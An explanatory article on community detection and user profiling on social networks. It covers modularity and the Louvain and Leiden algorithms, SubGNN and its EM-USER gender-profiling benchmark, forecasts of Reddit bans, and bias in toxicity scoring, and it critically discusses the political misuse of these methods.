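# Community Detection and User Profiling on Social Networks: Political Misuse, Surveillance and Safeguards

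## How accounts are sorted into groups and groups into labels

Community detection finds groups in a network from the pattern of its connections, without being told the groups in advance. User profiling builds a record of a person's traits, views or likely behaviour from data about them. The two often go together on social networks because the accounts a person follows, befriends or reposts are good evidence of who that person is. A platform can use these methods to find abusive communities and act against them. A government can use them to list its critics, a campaign to sort voters, and a company to infer what its customers never disclosed. The mathematics is much the same for all these uses, and most of it can be explained with a graph of six people.

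### Six people and seven friendships

Ana, Ben and Chloe sing in a choir and are all friends on the same site. Dan, Eva and Finn play football together and are also all friends there. Chloe and Dan share an office, and theirs is the only friendship between the choir and the team. A graph represents the six accounts as nodes and the seven friendships as edges, but doesn't record who sings or plays football. Any part of the graph, such as Dan, Eva, Finn and the three edges among them, is a subgraph. On real platforms, an edge may also represent a follow, a reply or a repost.

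Groups such as a choir or a team show up in a network of friendships because people who have something in common connect more often than people who don't. Sociologists call this homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of evidence for it, much of it from schools. In one study it describes, American third-graders had two thirds as many cross-race friendships as chance would have produced, and by middle school the figure was a tenth. Some similarity among friends is expected by chance, since members of a large majority mostly meet each other. McPherson and colleagues call that part baseline homophily and the excess over it inbreeding homophily. The second term is a little misleading, because the excess need not come from a preference for one's own kind. Schools, workplaces and clubs also bring similar people together.

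People also tend to connect with others who share their political views. The studies gathered in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (2026) found that Twitter users follow others of similar ideology, that retweets split into left and right camps, and that a shared party makes a new connection far more likely. If friends tend to be alike, whatever the cause, a profiler can use their data as evidence about a person who has posted nothing.

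### Scoring a division into groups

Suppose an analyst has only the seven edges and wants to recover the groups. Counting the edges that fall inside groups won't do, since putting all six people in one group captures every edge. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed a measure of how strong a division is, which researchers now call modularity. It subtracts what chance would give:

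Q = Σ_c [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities c. L_c is the number of edges with both ends inside community c, and m is the number of edges in the whole graph. d_c is the sum of the members' edge counts, so an edge inside the community counts twice and an edge leading out of it counts once. Every edge has two ends, so d_c/2m is the community's share of all the ends in the graph. If someone cut all the edges and rejoined the loose ends at random, a fraction of about (d_c/2m)² of the edges would land inside c.

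For the choir, L_c is 3 and m is 7. Ana and Ben have two friends each and Chloe has three, so d_c is also 7. The choir contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.1786. The football team contributes the same, and Q is 0.357. Other divisions of the same six people do worse:

| Division | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Choir and team | 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] | 0.357 |
| Chloe placed with the team | [1/7 − (4/14)²] + [4/7 − (10/14)²] | 0.122 |
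| Everyone in one group | 7/7 − (14/14)² | 0 |
| Everyone alone | 0 − (4 × 2² + 2 × 3²)/14² | −0.173 |

A program can try every division of six people, but the number of divisions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so programs take shortcuts on real platforms. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known shortcut, the Louvain method. It starts with each person in a separate group. It then takes the nodes one by one, computes how Q would change if the node joined each neighbour's group, and makes the best move if that move raises Q. Suppose Ana and Ben are already paired and Chloe is next. Joining them would add 0.163 to Q and joining Dan would add 0.051, so the program puts Chloe in the choir group. When no single move raises Q any more, the program shrinks each group to one node and repeats the procedure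 on the smaller graph, so that whole groups can merge. In this example a merger would lower Q from 0.357 to 0, so the search ends.

Each step uses only information about a node's immediate surroundings, so the method is very fast. In 2008 it divided a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023), a retrospective that reuses the original paper's title, counted just over 20,000 citations. Most standard software for network analysis now includes the method.

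The Louvain algorithm has a defect that went largely unnoticed for ten years. A node that holds a group together can move to another group, and the nodes it leaves behind may stay in one "community" with no path between them within it. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 16 percent of Louvain's communities in their tests were disconnected and up to 25 percent were badly connected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step between moving nodes and merging them. It checks whether each group should be split into smaller ones, then merges only the nodes that remain together. They proved that the communities it produces are always connected.

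Even a well-connected community with a high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Programs that maximise modularity find communities in random graphs, which have none, and they can also miss real ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, built a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully connected nodes and a single edge to the next group. Treating each group as its own community scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888, so a program that maximises the score wrongly merges them. Groups as loosely attached as these risk being merged when they have fewer than roughly √(m/2) internal edges, where m is the number of edges in the whole graph. In a graph of a million edges, that is about 700. Louvain keeps the divisions from its earlier rounds, in which the 30 groups are still separate, so an analyst can check them. An analyst who doesn't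 may record two small, barely connected clubs as a single organisation.

### Finding a group, naming a group, guessing about a person

The 2008 Louvain study also showed that calling patterns can reveal which language people speak. Blondel, Guillaume and their co-authors linked 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator according to how often they called each other over six months. The program found 36 communities with more than 10,000 customers each. In all but one of them, over 85 percent of the members spoke the same language, although the program did not use the operator's language records. The researchers saw this as a way to study a country's cohesion, and they mentioned religious and ethnic groups as further subjects.

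Belgium is perhaps the easiest case, since people seldom phone someone they can't talk to. Communities reveal a trait only if it affects who connects with whom. Even in Belgium the result did not hold for every language, because English-speaking customers were spread fairly evenly across the communities and membership would have done almost nothing to identify them.

The Belgian study involves separate tasks that people often confuse. Community detection ended when the program returned numbered groups. The names "French" and "Dutch" came afterwards from the customer records.

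In subgraph classification, somebody supplies the group, such as the members of a forum, and the program predicts a label for it. Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Subgraph Neural Networks*, stress that this is a fundamentally different problem from community detection. The members of a given group may sit in several unconnected parts of the graph, so a method that looks for dense clusters would generally not return them as one group.

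Attribute inference concerns one person. In those 35 large communities, guessing that a customer speaks the majority language of their community would be right more than 85 percent of the time, but it would nearly always be wrong for an English speaker. Methods for labelling groups can also be used to label one person. In one of the test problems that Alsentzer and colleagues built, the "group" is all the workouts that one user logged on a fitness site, and the label to predict is that user's gender.

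Confusing the grouping of accounts with the labelling of their politics produces errors. In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) did both on a Twitter-like platform. They found groups purely from who reposted whom. Separately, a language model read up to ten posts that each user had written or reposted and assigned a stance such as "supports_trump", "opposes_trump" or "neutral". Among the nearly one million accounts that discussed the Trump administration, the repost graph split into three groups. Opponents made up at least 78 percent of every group, and supporters were about 1 percent of all the accounts, so it would be wrong to assume that one of the groups was the president's supporters. Salloum and colleagues only spot-checked the stance labels and found that sarcasm and very short posts often misled the model, but no plausible error rate would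 turn the three groups into opposing camps.

### How a program represents people and texts

A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that describes each node by repeatedly combining its data with that of its neighbours. Every node starts with a list of numbers, which might encode the account's age or the words in its posts. In each round, the model computes a message from each neighbour's list, pools the messages, for instance by averaging them, and mixes the result into the node's own list. After one round, Ana's numbers depend on Ben and Chloe. After two, they also depend on Dan, whom Ana has never met. Training sets the exact mixing rule by adjusting the model's internal weights until its predictions fit examples with known labels. Homophily is a large part of why this works on social data, and it also means that a person cannot fully opt out by staying silent, because their neighbours'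 data can still inform the prediction.

The list of numbers that comes out is an embedding. It can represent an account, a group or a text, and training places similar things close together. Most of the individual numbers have no meaning a person could name, but the distance between two lists shows how similar the things they represent are. Salloum and colleagues turned each of about 1.3 million Bluesky posts into 4,096 numbers, compressed these to 128, and used a program to find dense clusters. The program found 81 topics without being given a list of topics to look for. Some were predictable, such as the war in Ukraine and frustration with the Democratic Party. Others were sexual subcultures, which shows that a method with no fixed question can reveal intimate matters nobody set out to study.

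A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of whether a text is abusive or hateful, usually a number between 0 and 1. The most widely used source of such scores in research has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score reflects the model's confidence on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic, which is true of no real forum. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a text is very toxic or that eight in ten readers would object to it. Researchers must also choose the threshold above which a text counts as toxic, and studies often don't report how they chose it. The model scores each text without information about its speaker, target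 or context, which causes some of the errors that later affect whole communities.

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but it will close after December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Users will get no direct help in moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so scores from different dates were already hard to compare, and after the closure nobody will be able to recompute them. To reduce the loss, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text.

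### Dual use and the change of label

A method has dual use if it serves both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. Alsentzer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their own program's ability to predict toxic communities could also be used for malicious political ends. Concern has since spread among the people who build the basic tools. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto for the quantitative study of collective behaviour, lists privacy risks and the danger that predictive models will be used to manipulate people. Renaud Lambiotte, a co-author, helped invent the Louvain method, and Barthelemy helped discover the resolution limit.

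Three misuses recur in the cases that follow. Manipulation means using knowledge about a person or group to steer what they believe or do in ways they would probably reject if they knew. Surveillance means watching people, or keeping lists of them, because of what they say or whom they know. Detailed profiling means compiling a record of one person that includes traits they never disclosed. These misuses overlap, since a profile can lead to a tailored message or a place on a watch list, but a profile can also stay in a database for years before anyone acts on it.

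Labeling groups by their politics requires no special algorithm. Suppose a moderation team trains a graph neural network (GNN) on a few hundred forums that its staff have labeled "abusive" or "harmless", and the model then labels thousands more. Someone could relabel the original forums "opposition" or "loyal" and retrain the model on the same graph with the same procedure. The model matches forums to categories without access to what the labels mean. The two uses differ in who supplies the labels and what happens to a forum's members once the forum is labeled.

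In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025) ran the Louvain algorithm on the graph of who reshared whom in early 2024. The five largest communities held 87 percent of the users. The researchers sampled 30 users from each, read their posts and wrote a short description of the community. They labelled Community 2, which had about a fifth of all users, "democrats". They also scored the posts for toxicity with the Detoxify model and rated the political leaning of the news sites that users linked to. Community 2 leaned left and had the highest toxicity of the five by a small margin. For its median member, 3.7 percent of posts counted as toxic.

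Nogara and colleagues wanted to describe a young platform, and they released no lists of accounts. But anyone with their files could sort the communities by toxicity or by politics, and Community 2 would stand out either way, because it is both the most toxic community and the largest English-speaking political group on the site. A moderator who started with the most toxic community would therefore be targeting that political group first, even without a political aim.

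## An algorithm for classifying groups and its authors' warning

Alsentzer and colleagues at Harvard and MIT developed SubGNN, the program behind the 2020 warning about malicious political uses, to help doctors diagnose rare diseases. A patient's symptoms are a few nodes in a large graph that links related symptoms. Together, those nodes form a subgraph that represents the patient, and the diagnosis is the subgraph's label. Nothing in the program is specific to medicine, so the nodes can also represent social network accounts.

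### Why an average is not enough

A graph neural network produces an embedding for every node. Averaging the members' embeddings is the obvious way to represent a group, but it loses much of the information about how the members are connected. Suppose Ana, Ben and Finn, from the graph of six friends, start a book club. Ana and Ben are friends, but Finn knows neither of them, so the club has two components, meaning pieces with no path between them inside the group. The only path from one to the other runs through Chloe and Dan, who aren't members. An average of the three members' embeddings retains very little of this structure.

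Another shortcut is to cut the club out of the network and treat it as a small graph of its own, which discards Chloe and Dan altogether. Alsentzer and colleagues tried both shortcuts on artificial graphs with three classes of group, where blind guessing would be right about a third of the time. When the classes depended on how densely the members were connected, averaging scored 0.429 and the cut-out graph 0.803. When they depended on the share of possible outside connections that a group actually had, the cut-out graph fell to 0.329 and averaging managed 0.358. SubGNN scored 0.919 and 0.629. (These are micro-F1 scores. For a task with one label per group, micro-F1 is simply the share of groups that the program labels correctly.)

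Real groups are also harder to classify because they vary in size. They share members and edges, so a program can't treat them as independent examples.

### From anchor patches to a label

In an ordinary graph neural network, each node receives messages from its neighbours. In SubGNN, each component of a group receives messages from small samples of the graph, which Alsentzer and colleagues call anchor patches. A patch can be a single node or a small connected piece, and some patches lie far from the group. The message from a patch A to a component c of the group S is

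MSG_X = γ_X(S_c, A) · a

Here a is the patch's embedding (a list of numbers), and γ_X is a similarity between the component and the patch, from 0 to 1. X stands for one of three channels, each describing a different aspect of the group. The message is therefore the patch's embedding, scaled down more when the patch is less similar to the component.

The position channel measures similarity by closeness. γ is 1/(d + 1), where d is the average length of the shortest paths between component and patch. If Dan is the patch, Ana and Ben are each two steps away, so their component receives a third of Dan's embedding. Finn is one step away and receives half. If Chloe is the patch instead, Ana and Ben receive half and Finn receives a third. Alsentzer and colleagues tried between 50 and 200 patches for comparing groups with the rest of the graph. With that many, the weights locate each component by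 its distances from known places in the graph.

The program adds up the messages that reach a component, attaches the sum to the component's current list of numbers, and multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights. A simple nonlinear function then produces the component's new list for the next round. However, the sum doesn't show which patch contributed what, and the distances mean little without that information. For position and structure, the program therefore also keeps the messages in a table with one row per patch and computes its output from the separate rows.

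Each channel has an internal and a border part:

| Channel | Internal part | Border part |
|---|---|---|
| Position | How far apart the group's components are | How far the group is from other parts of the graph |
| Neighbourhood | Which nodes belong to the group | Which nodes lie within a step or two of it |
| Structure | How the members connect to each other | How the members connect to outsiders |

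Each channel uses different patches. For border position, every group gets the same patches so that their positions can be compared. For neighbourhood, the patches are members of the group or nodes close by. The structure channel uses small connected pieces from anywhere in the graph and compares shapes instead of distances. The program counts each node's edges, sorts the counts, and compares the component's list with the patch's by dynamic time warping, a technique for matching sequences of unequal length. If it counts only the edges inside each piece, the list is 1, 1 for Ana and Ben and 2, 2, 2 for the football team. Two groups with no ties to each other can look alike because their members connect in the same way.

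Finally, the program joins the outputs of the channels and rounds, sums the components into one embedding for the whole group, and passes it to an ordinary three-layer classifier, which predicts the label. Training on labelled groups sets the weights.

SubGNN can perform worse with all three channels than with one. In the artificial task of telling groups with one component from groups with several, the position channel alone scored 0.958, but all three together scored 0.726. Anyone who applies SubGNN to a new kind of group therefore has to test which channels to use.

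### Eight datasets, one of them about people

Alsentzer and colleagues built eight datasets. Four are artificial, with 221 to 250 groups each, and test whether the program can recognise a known property such as density. The other four use real data:

| Dataset | Group and label | Groups | SubGNN | Averaging | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI-BP | Proteins; one of 6 cellular functions | 1,591 | 0.599 | 0.297 | 0.398 |
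| HPO-METAB | Symptoms; one of 6 types of metabolic disease | 2,400 | 0.537 | 0.443 | 0.452 |
| HPO-NEURO | Symptoms; one or more of 10 types of neurological disease | 4,000 | 0.644 | 0.490 | 0.535 |
| EM-USER | One person's workouts; that person's gender | 324 | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.859 |

EM-USER comes from Endomondo, a social network for people who record their exercise, and Alsentzer and colleagues call it "a user profiling task". The graph has 57,333 workouts as nodes and about 4.6 million edges, which link workouts that multiple users completed. Each of the 324 users is represented by a subgraph, which on average has 155 workouts in about 52 components. The label to predict is the user's gender, but the same set-up could be used for any other characteristic for which someone had labels.

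SubGNN beat simple averaging by 0.008. The test set contained about 15 percent of the users, roughly 49 people, so the advantage amounts to less than half a person. Sub2Vec, a method from 2018, scored highest. It takes random walks inside each group and processes them with a technique for embedding paragraphs of text. The version that encodes structure scored 0.859, a lead of about two people over SubGNN.

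SubGNN did come first on another measure, the AUC, which is the chance that the program ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order. SubGNN reached 0.947, Sub2Vec Structure 0.936 and averaging 0.896. An advertiser who wants only the thousand people on a list most likely to be women would care more about the ranking than about how many people the program classifies correctly. SubGNN's scores also varied less than those of averaging over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.040 against 0.138.

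Still, a profiler would have gained very little from SubGNN here. Averaging relies on embeddings from a network already trained on the whole graph, but such embeddings were standard by 2020. Anyone with the Endomondo data could have classified about four fifths of the users correctly without SubGNN. This weakens the fear that publishing the algorithm gave profilers a new ability, at least for a trait like gender in data like these.

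Political groups may be different. SubGNN beat the best alternative by between 8 and 20 points on the protein and disease tasks, so it evidently helps when there are many classes and the groups are complicated. Whether classifying a forum's politics is more like predicting a runner's gender or the function of a set of proteins would have to be tested, and none of the eight datasets can be used to do that.

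### The warning and the remedy

The warning appears in the broader-impact section that the NeurIPS conference required that year. Alsentzer and colleagues first list diagnosis, drug development and the prediction of toxic behaviour on social media as good uses. They then warn that the ability to predict toxic communities can't be separated from the ability to exploit the same networks for "malicious political and social purposes". They name "high-resolution user profiling" as the other broad class of harm. They add that bias can enter at every stage of a model's development.

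The benefit and the harm they described were both conjecture when they wrote. They had not tested SubGNN on toxic or political communities, though other researchers have made forecasts about harmful communities on Reddit. To use the program against a set of political groups, someone would need the surrounding graph, labels for perhaps a few hundred example groups, and each group's membership. Getting the membership is an obstacle for anyone outside the platform. *Models and Benchmarks for Representation Learning of Partially Observed Subgraphs* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2022) points out that SubGNN assumes every group is fully observed. A platform can meet that condition for its own forums, but a ministry that knows a third of a dissident network's members can't.

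Computing time was another obstacle. When Dongkwan Kim and Alice Oh, researchers at the Korean institute KAIST, later tried to run SubGNN on the protein dataset, the preparatory calculations took more than 48 hours for a graph of only 17,080 nodes. Researchers have since overcome both obstacles, and they needed no sinister motive to do so. Kim, Jin and colleagues designed their own model for groups with missing members, and several teams have greatly reduced the computing time.

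Alsentzer and colleagues say that they released the disease and protein datasets largely to help steer researchers towards beneficial uses. This is the only concrete remedy in their statement, apart from which they call for vigilance. They put no restriction on the code, which anyone can download.

The remedy makes some sense, because machine learning researchers tend to work on whatever has a convenient benchmark, and a free dataset of rare diseases may well draw effort towards rare diseases. But it can only influence people who choose their problems that way. A government or political consultancy that wants to classify groups has its own data and labels. And since SubGNN is a general method, improvements made for diagnosis can also be used on any other graph.

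A larger difficulty is that the public release also includes EM-USER, a dataset intended for user profiling, which the statement names as a source of harm. In explaining their remedy, Alsentzer and colleagues mention the disease and protein data but not EM-USER. They probably included it only to show that their method works in social as well as biological and medical domains. The dataset itself is not dangerous, since it covers 324 people and uses a label that many users of a fitness site would show on their profiles anyway. But if releasing data influences what a field works on, releasing a profiling benchmark encourages work on profiling.

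### EM-USER as a benchmark

Later researchers reused all four real datasets. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *GLASS*, argued that SubGNN was too complicated for what it achieved and only slightly better than a plain graph neural network. Their method marks each node as inside or outside the group and otherwise uses a plain network. Jacob, Louis and Salehi-Abari (2023), in *Stochastic Subgraph Neighborhood Pooling for Subgraph Classification*, combined the members' embeddings with those of a random sample of nodes around the group. They also reprinted a plain network's score of 0.847 on EM-USER, the gender task, which is higher than SubGNN's 0.816.

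In *Translating Subgraphs to Nodes Makes Simple GNNs Strong and Efficient for Subgraph Representation Learning*, Kim and Oh (2022) shrank each group to a single node, which cut the Endomondo graph from 57,333 nodes to about 320. In *Generalizing Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels to Subgraphs*, Kim and Oh (2024) replaced neural networks with a procedure from 1968. It starts with every node the same colour and repeatedly recolours each node according to its neighbours' colours, so that nodes in different surroundings end up with different colours. The program counts the colours among each user's workouts, and a standard classifier compares the counts. In *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally*, Wang and Zhang (2025) gave every node some random numbers, which help a network tell otherwise identical nodes apart.

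| Method | Micro-F1 on EM-USER |
|---|---|
| SubGNN, 2020 | 0.816 |
| Wang and Zhang, inside/outside marks | 0.888 |
| Jacob and colleagues, sampled surroundings | 0.888 (0.906 with new samples in every training round) |
| Kim and Oh, groups as nodes | 0.890 |
| Kim and Oh, colour counts | 0.918 (0.939 with node embeddings added) |
| Wang and Zhang, random noise | 0.902 |

The small differences between the top scores mean little. Kim and Oh tested their colour-counting method on 49 people, so a score of 0.918 is 45 people classified correctly and 0.939 is 46. They also chose their settings from well over a thousand combinations, and with so few users some of the gain may be luck. The rise from about 40 correct answers to about 45 is more believable, since several teams came close to it using different methods.

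At least for classifying gender on Endomondo, data is harder to come by than computing power or an effective method. The winning method was also the fastest to train. It took 9.6 seconds without a graphics processor, whereas SubGNN took 108 seconds and Wang and Zhang's inside/outside method took more than an hour and a quarter. Simple techniques also did well in the 2025 experiments. A basic network without usable node data scored 0.641, and the same network with raw random numbers scored 0.896. Processing the noise more elaborately added only 0.006 on this dataset.

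In Kim and Oh's experiments, the colour counts gave the correct gender in 33 of 49 cases when they were based only on the connections among a user's own workouts, and in 44 when they used the colours from the entire graph. Much of the information that revealed a user's gender therefore came from how that user's workouts fitted into everyone else's records.

The later scores do not fit the steering argument well, because the field advanced furthest on the profiling task, EM-USER. Across these papers, the best result on EM-USER closed two thirds of the gap between SubGNN's score and a perfect one, while the best results on the three biomedical tasks closed between 12 and 22 percent. The comparison is not a fair one, since telling two classes apart, as EM-USER requires, is easier than telling six or ten apart. Researchers did also work on the disease tasks.

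Two later papers that use the dataset do not repeat the warning. Jacob and colleagues list finding toxic or violence-inciting communities as their first application and say that the EM-USER task is to predict a user's gender, but their discussion is about accuracy and speed. In the main text of their colour-counting paper, Kim and Oh use EM-USER to represent "social networks" and report that it has two classes, but do not say what the classes are.

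Kim and Oh's earlier paper, published by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, does have an impact statement. In it, they explain that because their method passes messages between all the groups in a batch, the majority could have too much influence on the predictions. They advise caution in tasks with sensitive attributes and add that the tasks in the paper are unrelated to this concern. But they write in their appendix that the EM-USER task is to "profile a user's gender". If men outnumbered women in a batch, the bias they describe could produce more errors for women, and the overall scores they report would not reveal it.

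Wang and Zhang also included an impact statement in their 2025 paper. They mention faster drug discovery, more efficient traffic and better recommendations on social networks, and conclude that no consequence needs highlighting as a potential risk. The same paper reports the gender predictions in a column headed "em-user".

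## Forecasting which Reddit communities will be banned

Before SubGNN, other researchers tried to forecast which communities would turn harmful. They studied Reddit, where researchers don't have to detect communities because the site is already divided into forums called subreddits, each with a name, a subject and volunteer moderators. Reddit's paid administrators can ban a subreddit or quarantine it, which hides it from the front page and search results. In 2019 there were about 138,000 active subreddits, and the few administrators mostly acted after users or journalists complained.

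In *To Act or React?*, Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues (2019) tested whether Reddit's administrators could have predicted which communities would become problematic. In *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?*, Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues (2022; preprint 2021) repeated the work with more data and a simulation of everyday use. The data end in October 2018 and April 2020, respectively, so both studies describe an earlier Reddit.

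### Shared members as a warning sign

In 2019 the researchers used three labels. They called a subreddit "dangerous" if Reddit had banned or quarantined it (38 cases) and "hateful" if users and the press often reported it but Reddit had not acted against it (118 cases). They labeled a random sample of 190 popular subreddits "other". In the later study they dropped the "hateful" label and compared 264 banned or quarantined subreddits, which they called "problematic", with the 3,000 most active ones that Reddit had not acted against. Reddit announces few of its bans, so they looked for ban notices on the pages of subreddits that had become inactive.

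The researchers split each subreddit's life into quarters and computed the same features for each, such as the numbers of comments, moderators and removed posts. The most useful features came from a graph in which the subreddits are nodes and an edge joins two subreddits that share users. For example, if 200 of a subreddit's 1,000 active users have also posted in banned communities, a program can count them without analyzing their posts' text. For the later study, they added toxicity scores from Perspective API, counts of different types of words, the similarity of a subreddit's vocabulary to that of banned ones, and mentions in the news and elsewhere on Reddit.

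They chose simple models so that administrators could see which features drove a prediction. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, did best:

| Part of the subreddit's life used | 2019: accuracy over three labels | 2022: AUC | 2022: F1 for "problematic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 89% | 93% | 68% |
| First half | 90% | 95% | 78% |
| First three quarters | 90% | 96% | 84% |
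| All of it | 90% | 97% | 88% |

A program that always answered "other" would have been right 58 percent of the time in 2019. F1 for a single label combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of problematic communities that the program flags. If the two are equal, an F1 of 68 percent means that about a third of the early flags were wrong and that the program missed about a third of the problematic communities. The AUC for the same predictions is much higher because it doesn't depend on how rare those communities are.

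In the 2019 study, ties to hateful and banned communities were the best predictor of a ban. In the later study, the best predictor was the number of users who had once been active in banned communities. Negative mentions, toxic comments and removed comments came next but were clearly less predictive. The predictive value of users' past ties probably explains why the forecasts worked so early. In the 2019 data, the topics of banned subreddits shifted sharply only just before the ban, but members already had a history in other communities when they joined.

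However, a banned subreddit's life ends with the ban, so only someone who already knows the date of the ban can tell when the first quarter ends. The simulation in the later study avoids this problem. Habib and colleagues trained a random forest on data from the first half of 2018 and used it to flag subreddits from July's data alone. They then added the bans it had missed to the training data and repeated the procedure every month until April 2020.

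The program flagged 106 communities an average of 9.3 months before Reddit banned or quarantined them. It missed 26 others, many of them about eating disorders. Reddit had taken no action on that subject until it banned several such groups at once for encouraging self-harm. With these examples in its training data, the program correctly flagged a similar group, r/thinspocommunity.

The program also flagged 43 communities that Reddit had still not acted against, among them r/MensRights and r/KotakuInAction. Habib and colleagues suggest that the administrators may have overlooked these, citing slurs and hate speech in r/KotakuInAction. That may be so, but no flag can count as an error if a later ban is taken as proof that the program was right and the lack of one as proof that the administrators were slow.

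In 2019, the program kept classifying r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, as dangerous. This counted as an error because Reddit still allowed the forum, but Reddit banned it in June 2020. The program also kept classifying r/inceltears as dangerous, which counted as an error too. That forum is for mocking incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. A program that counts shared users can't easily tell a movement's critics from its members, because both post in the same places.

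### Why most flags can be wrong

In the simulation, 71 percent of the flags preceded a ban or quarantine. The figure would be lower across all of Reddit, where the share of problematic subreddits must be far below the study's roughly 8 percent.

The following numbers are illustrative. Let 0.5 percent of 138,000 communities be harmful, which makes 690. Let a program have 90 percent sensitivity (another word for recall) and 95 percent specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 95 percent of the harmless communities. It catches 621 harmful ones. It also flags 5 percent of the 137,310 harmless ones, or about 6,870. The share of flags that are right is

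621 / (621 + 6,866) ≈ 8%

Nothing is wrong with the program. Harmless communities outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. An administrator can raise the threshold for a flag or have people check each one:

| Procedure | Harmful communities found | Harmless communities flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 621 | 6,866 | 8% |
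| Higher threshold: 60% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity | 414 | 687 | 38% |
| First program, then human review | 559 | 343 | 62% |
| Error rates from the 2022 simulation | 554 | 1,968 | 22% |

The higher threshold leaves 276 harmful communities unflagged instead of 69. The third row assumes that reviewers confirm 90 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the wrong ones. At half an hour per community, they would need about 3,700 hours, and the gain shrinks if they misread the same slang as the program. The last row extrapolates from the simulation's 106 hits, 26 misses and 43 unconfirmed flags to the whole site. This is a generous assumption because small subreddits offer less data than popular ones.

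The same arithmetic matters more for forecasts about individuals. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict who would join r/incels, which Reddit banned in November 2017. It compared 195 people who became regulars there with 293,098 who never posted there but were active in some of the same subreddits. The features included how toxic a person's comments were, how toxic the discussions they joined were, and incel slang. A random forest reached 91.3 percent precision and 88.7 percent recall.

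However, Bertani and colleagues trained and tested the program on balanced samples, with as many future members as other users. Those two figures imply that the program wrongly flags about 8 percent of the other users. Among all 293,293 people in the study, it would find about 173 of the 195 future members and wrongly flag some 25,000 other people. Bertani and colleagues propose using such features for early interventions with users at risk, but these interventions would reach more than 140 people who never joined for each one who did.

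### What a ban records

A model trained on past bans can only predict which communities Reddit will ban. The 2019 study lists several bans that followed bad publicity. Reddit banned r/pizzagate after a restaurant in Washington began receiving threats from people who believed the forum's story of a child-trafficking ring. It banned several gun-trading forums in March 2018, after a school shooting in Florida revived 2014 articles about them. In each case, the company acted on conduct that had been visible for some time. Negative press was also among the five best predictors in the later study, so the program's predictions partly reflected Reddit's sensitivity to the press.

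Reddit's rules also changed. Reddit did not prohibit incitement to violence in those words until October 2017, so a model trained on earlier bans would have had few examples of it. The label "problematic" also covers more than one kind of harm. The 106 successes include r/soccerstreams, which Reddit banned for piracy.

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) analysed comments that subreddit moderators had removed and scored words and phrases by how strongly they were associated with removal. Simple tables of these scores predicted removals about as well as neural networks did. They also showed that communities with seemingly the same norms enforced them quite differently, for instance in how much coarse language they tolerated. Models trained on different forums could therefore make opposite predictions about the same comment, even if each accurately reflected its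 training data.

Platform policies and users' language both change over time. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025) reviews about 50 studies that try to predict abusive behaviour online and finds that most train and test their models on fixed datasets, although slang and evasion tactics change constantly. More than 83 percent of the datasets are in English, and few researchers have checked whether a model built for one platform works on another. The field also has no shared benchmark, so it's hard to say how much forecasts have improved since 2019.

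### Whose speech counts as toxic

Toxicity scores add their own errors, which affect some groups more than others. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2022) recounts some of the evidence. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that harmless tweets in African-American English, such as "I saw his ass yesterday", could score above 90 percent for toxicity. Dias Oliva and colleagues found in 2021 that drag queens' Twitter accounts had higher average toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. Classifiers are highly sensitive to single words, and some groups use words among themselves that would be insults from anyone else.

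Averaging over a whole forum doesn't remove this kind of error, because the members tend to share a dialect. A forum for Black or gay users could look toxic every month even if none of its posts were abusive.

Kurrek and colleagues tested whether a classifier makes fewer such mistakes when given the subreddit where a comment appeared. They used 39,811 Reddit comments containing slurs, which people had labeled as derogatory, reclaimed or other uses. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8, flagged 53 percent of the reclaimed uses. BERT, a language model they trained on these comments, wrongly flagged 47.2 percent. With the subreddit's name added, BERT wrongly flagged 39.6 percent and still caught 88 percent of the derogatory comments. The name also helps when a word has an unrelated meaning, as on a forum for Honda owners, where a slur for transgender people is usually short for "transmission".

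Adding the subreddit's name corrected 1,364 of BERT's decisions and spoiled 1,067 others, a modest overall gain. The abusive comments that BERT newly recognised came largely from hostile subreddits, which suggests that it was partly classifying comments by their subreddit's reputation. Scores produced this way are poor evidence for forecasting a community's fate, since they already reflect its reputation.

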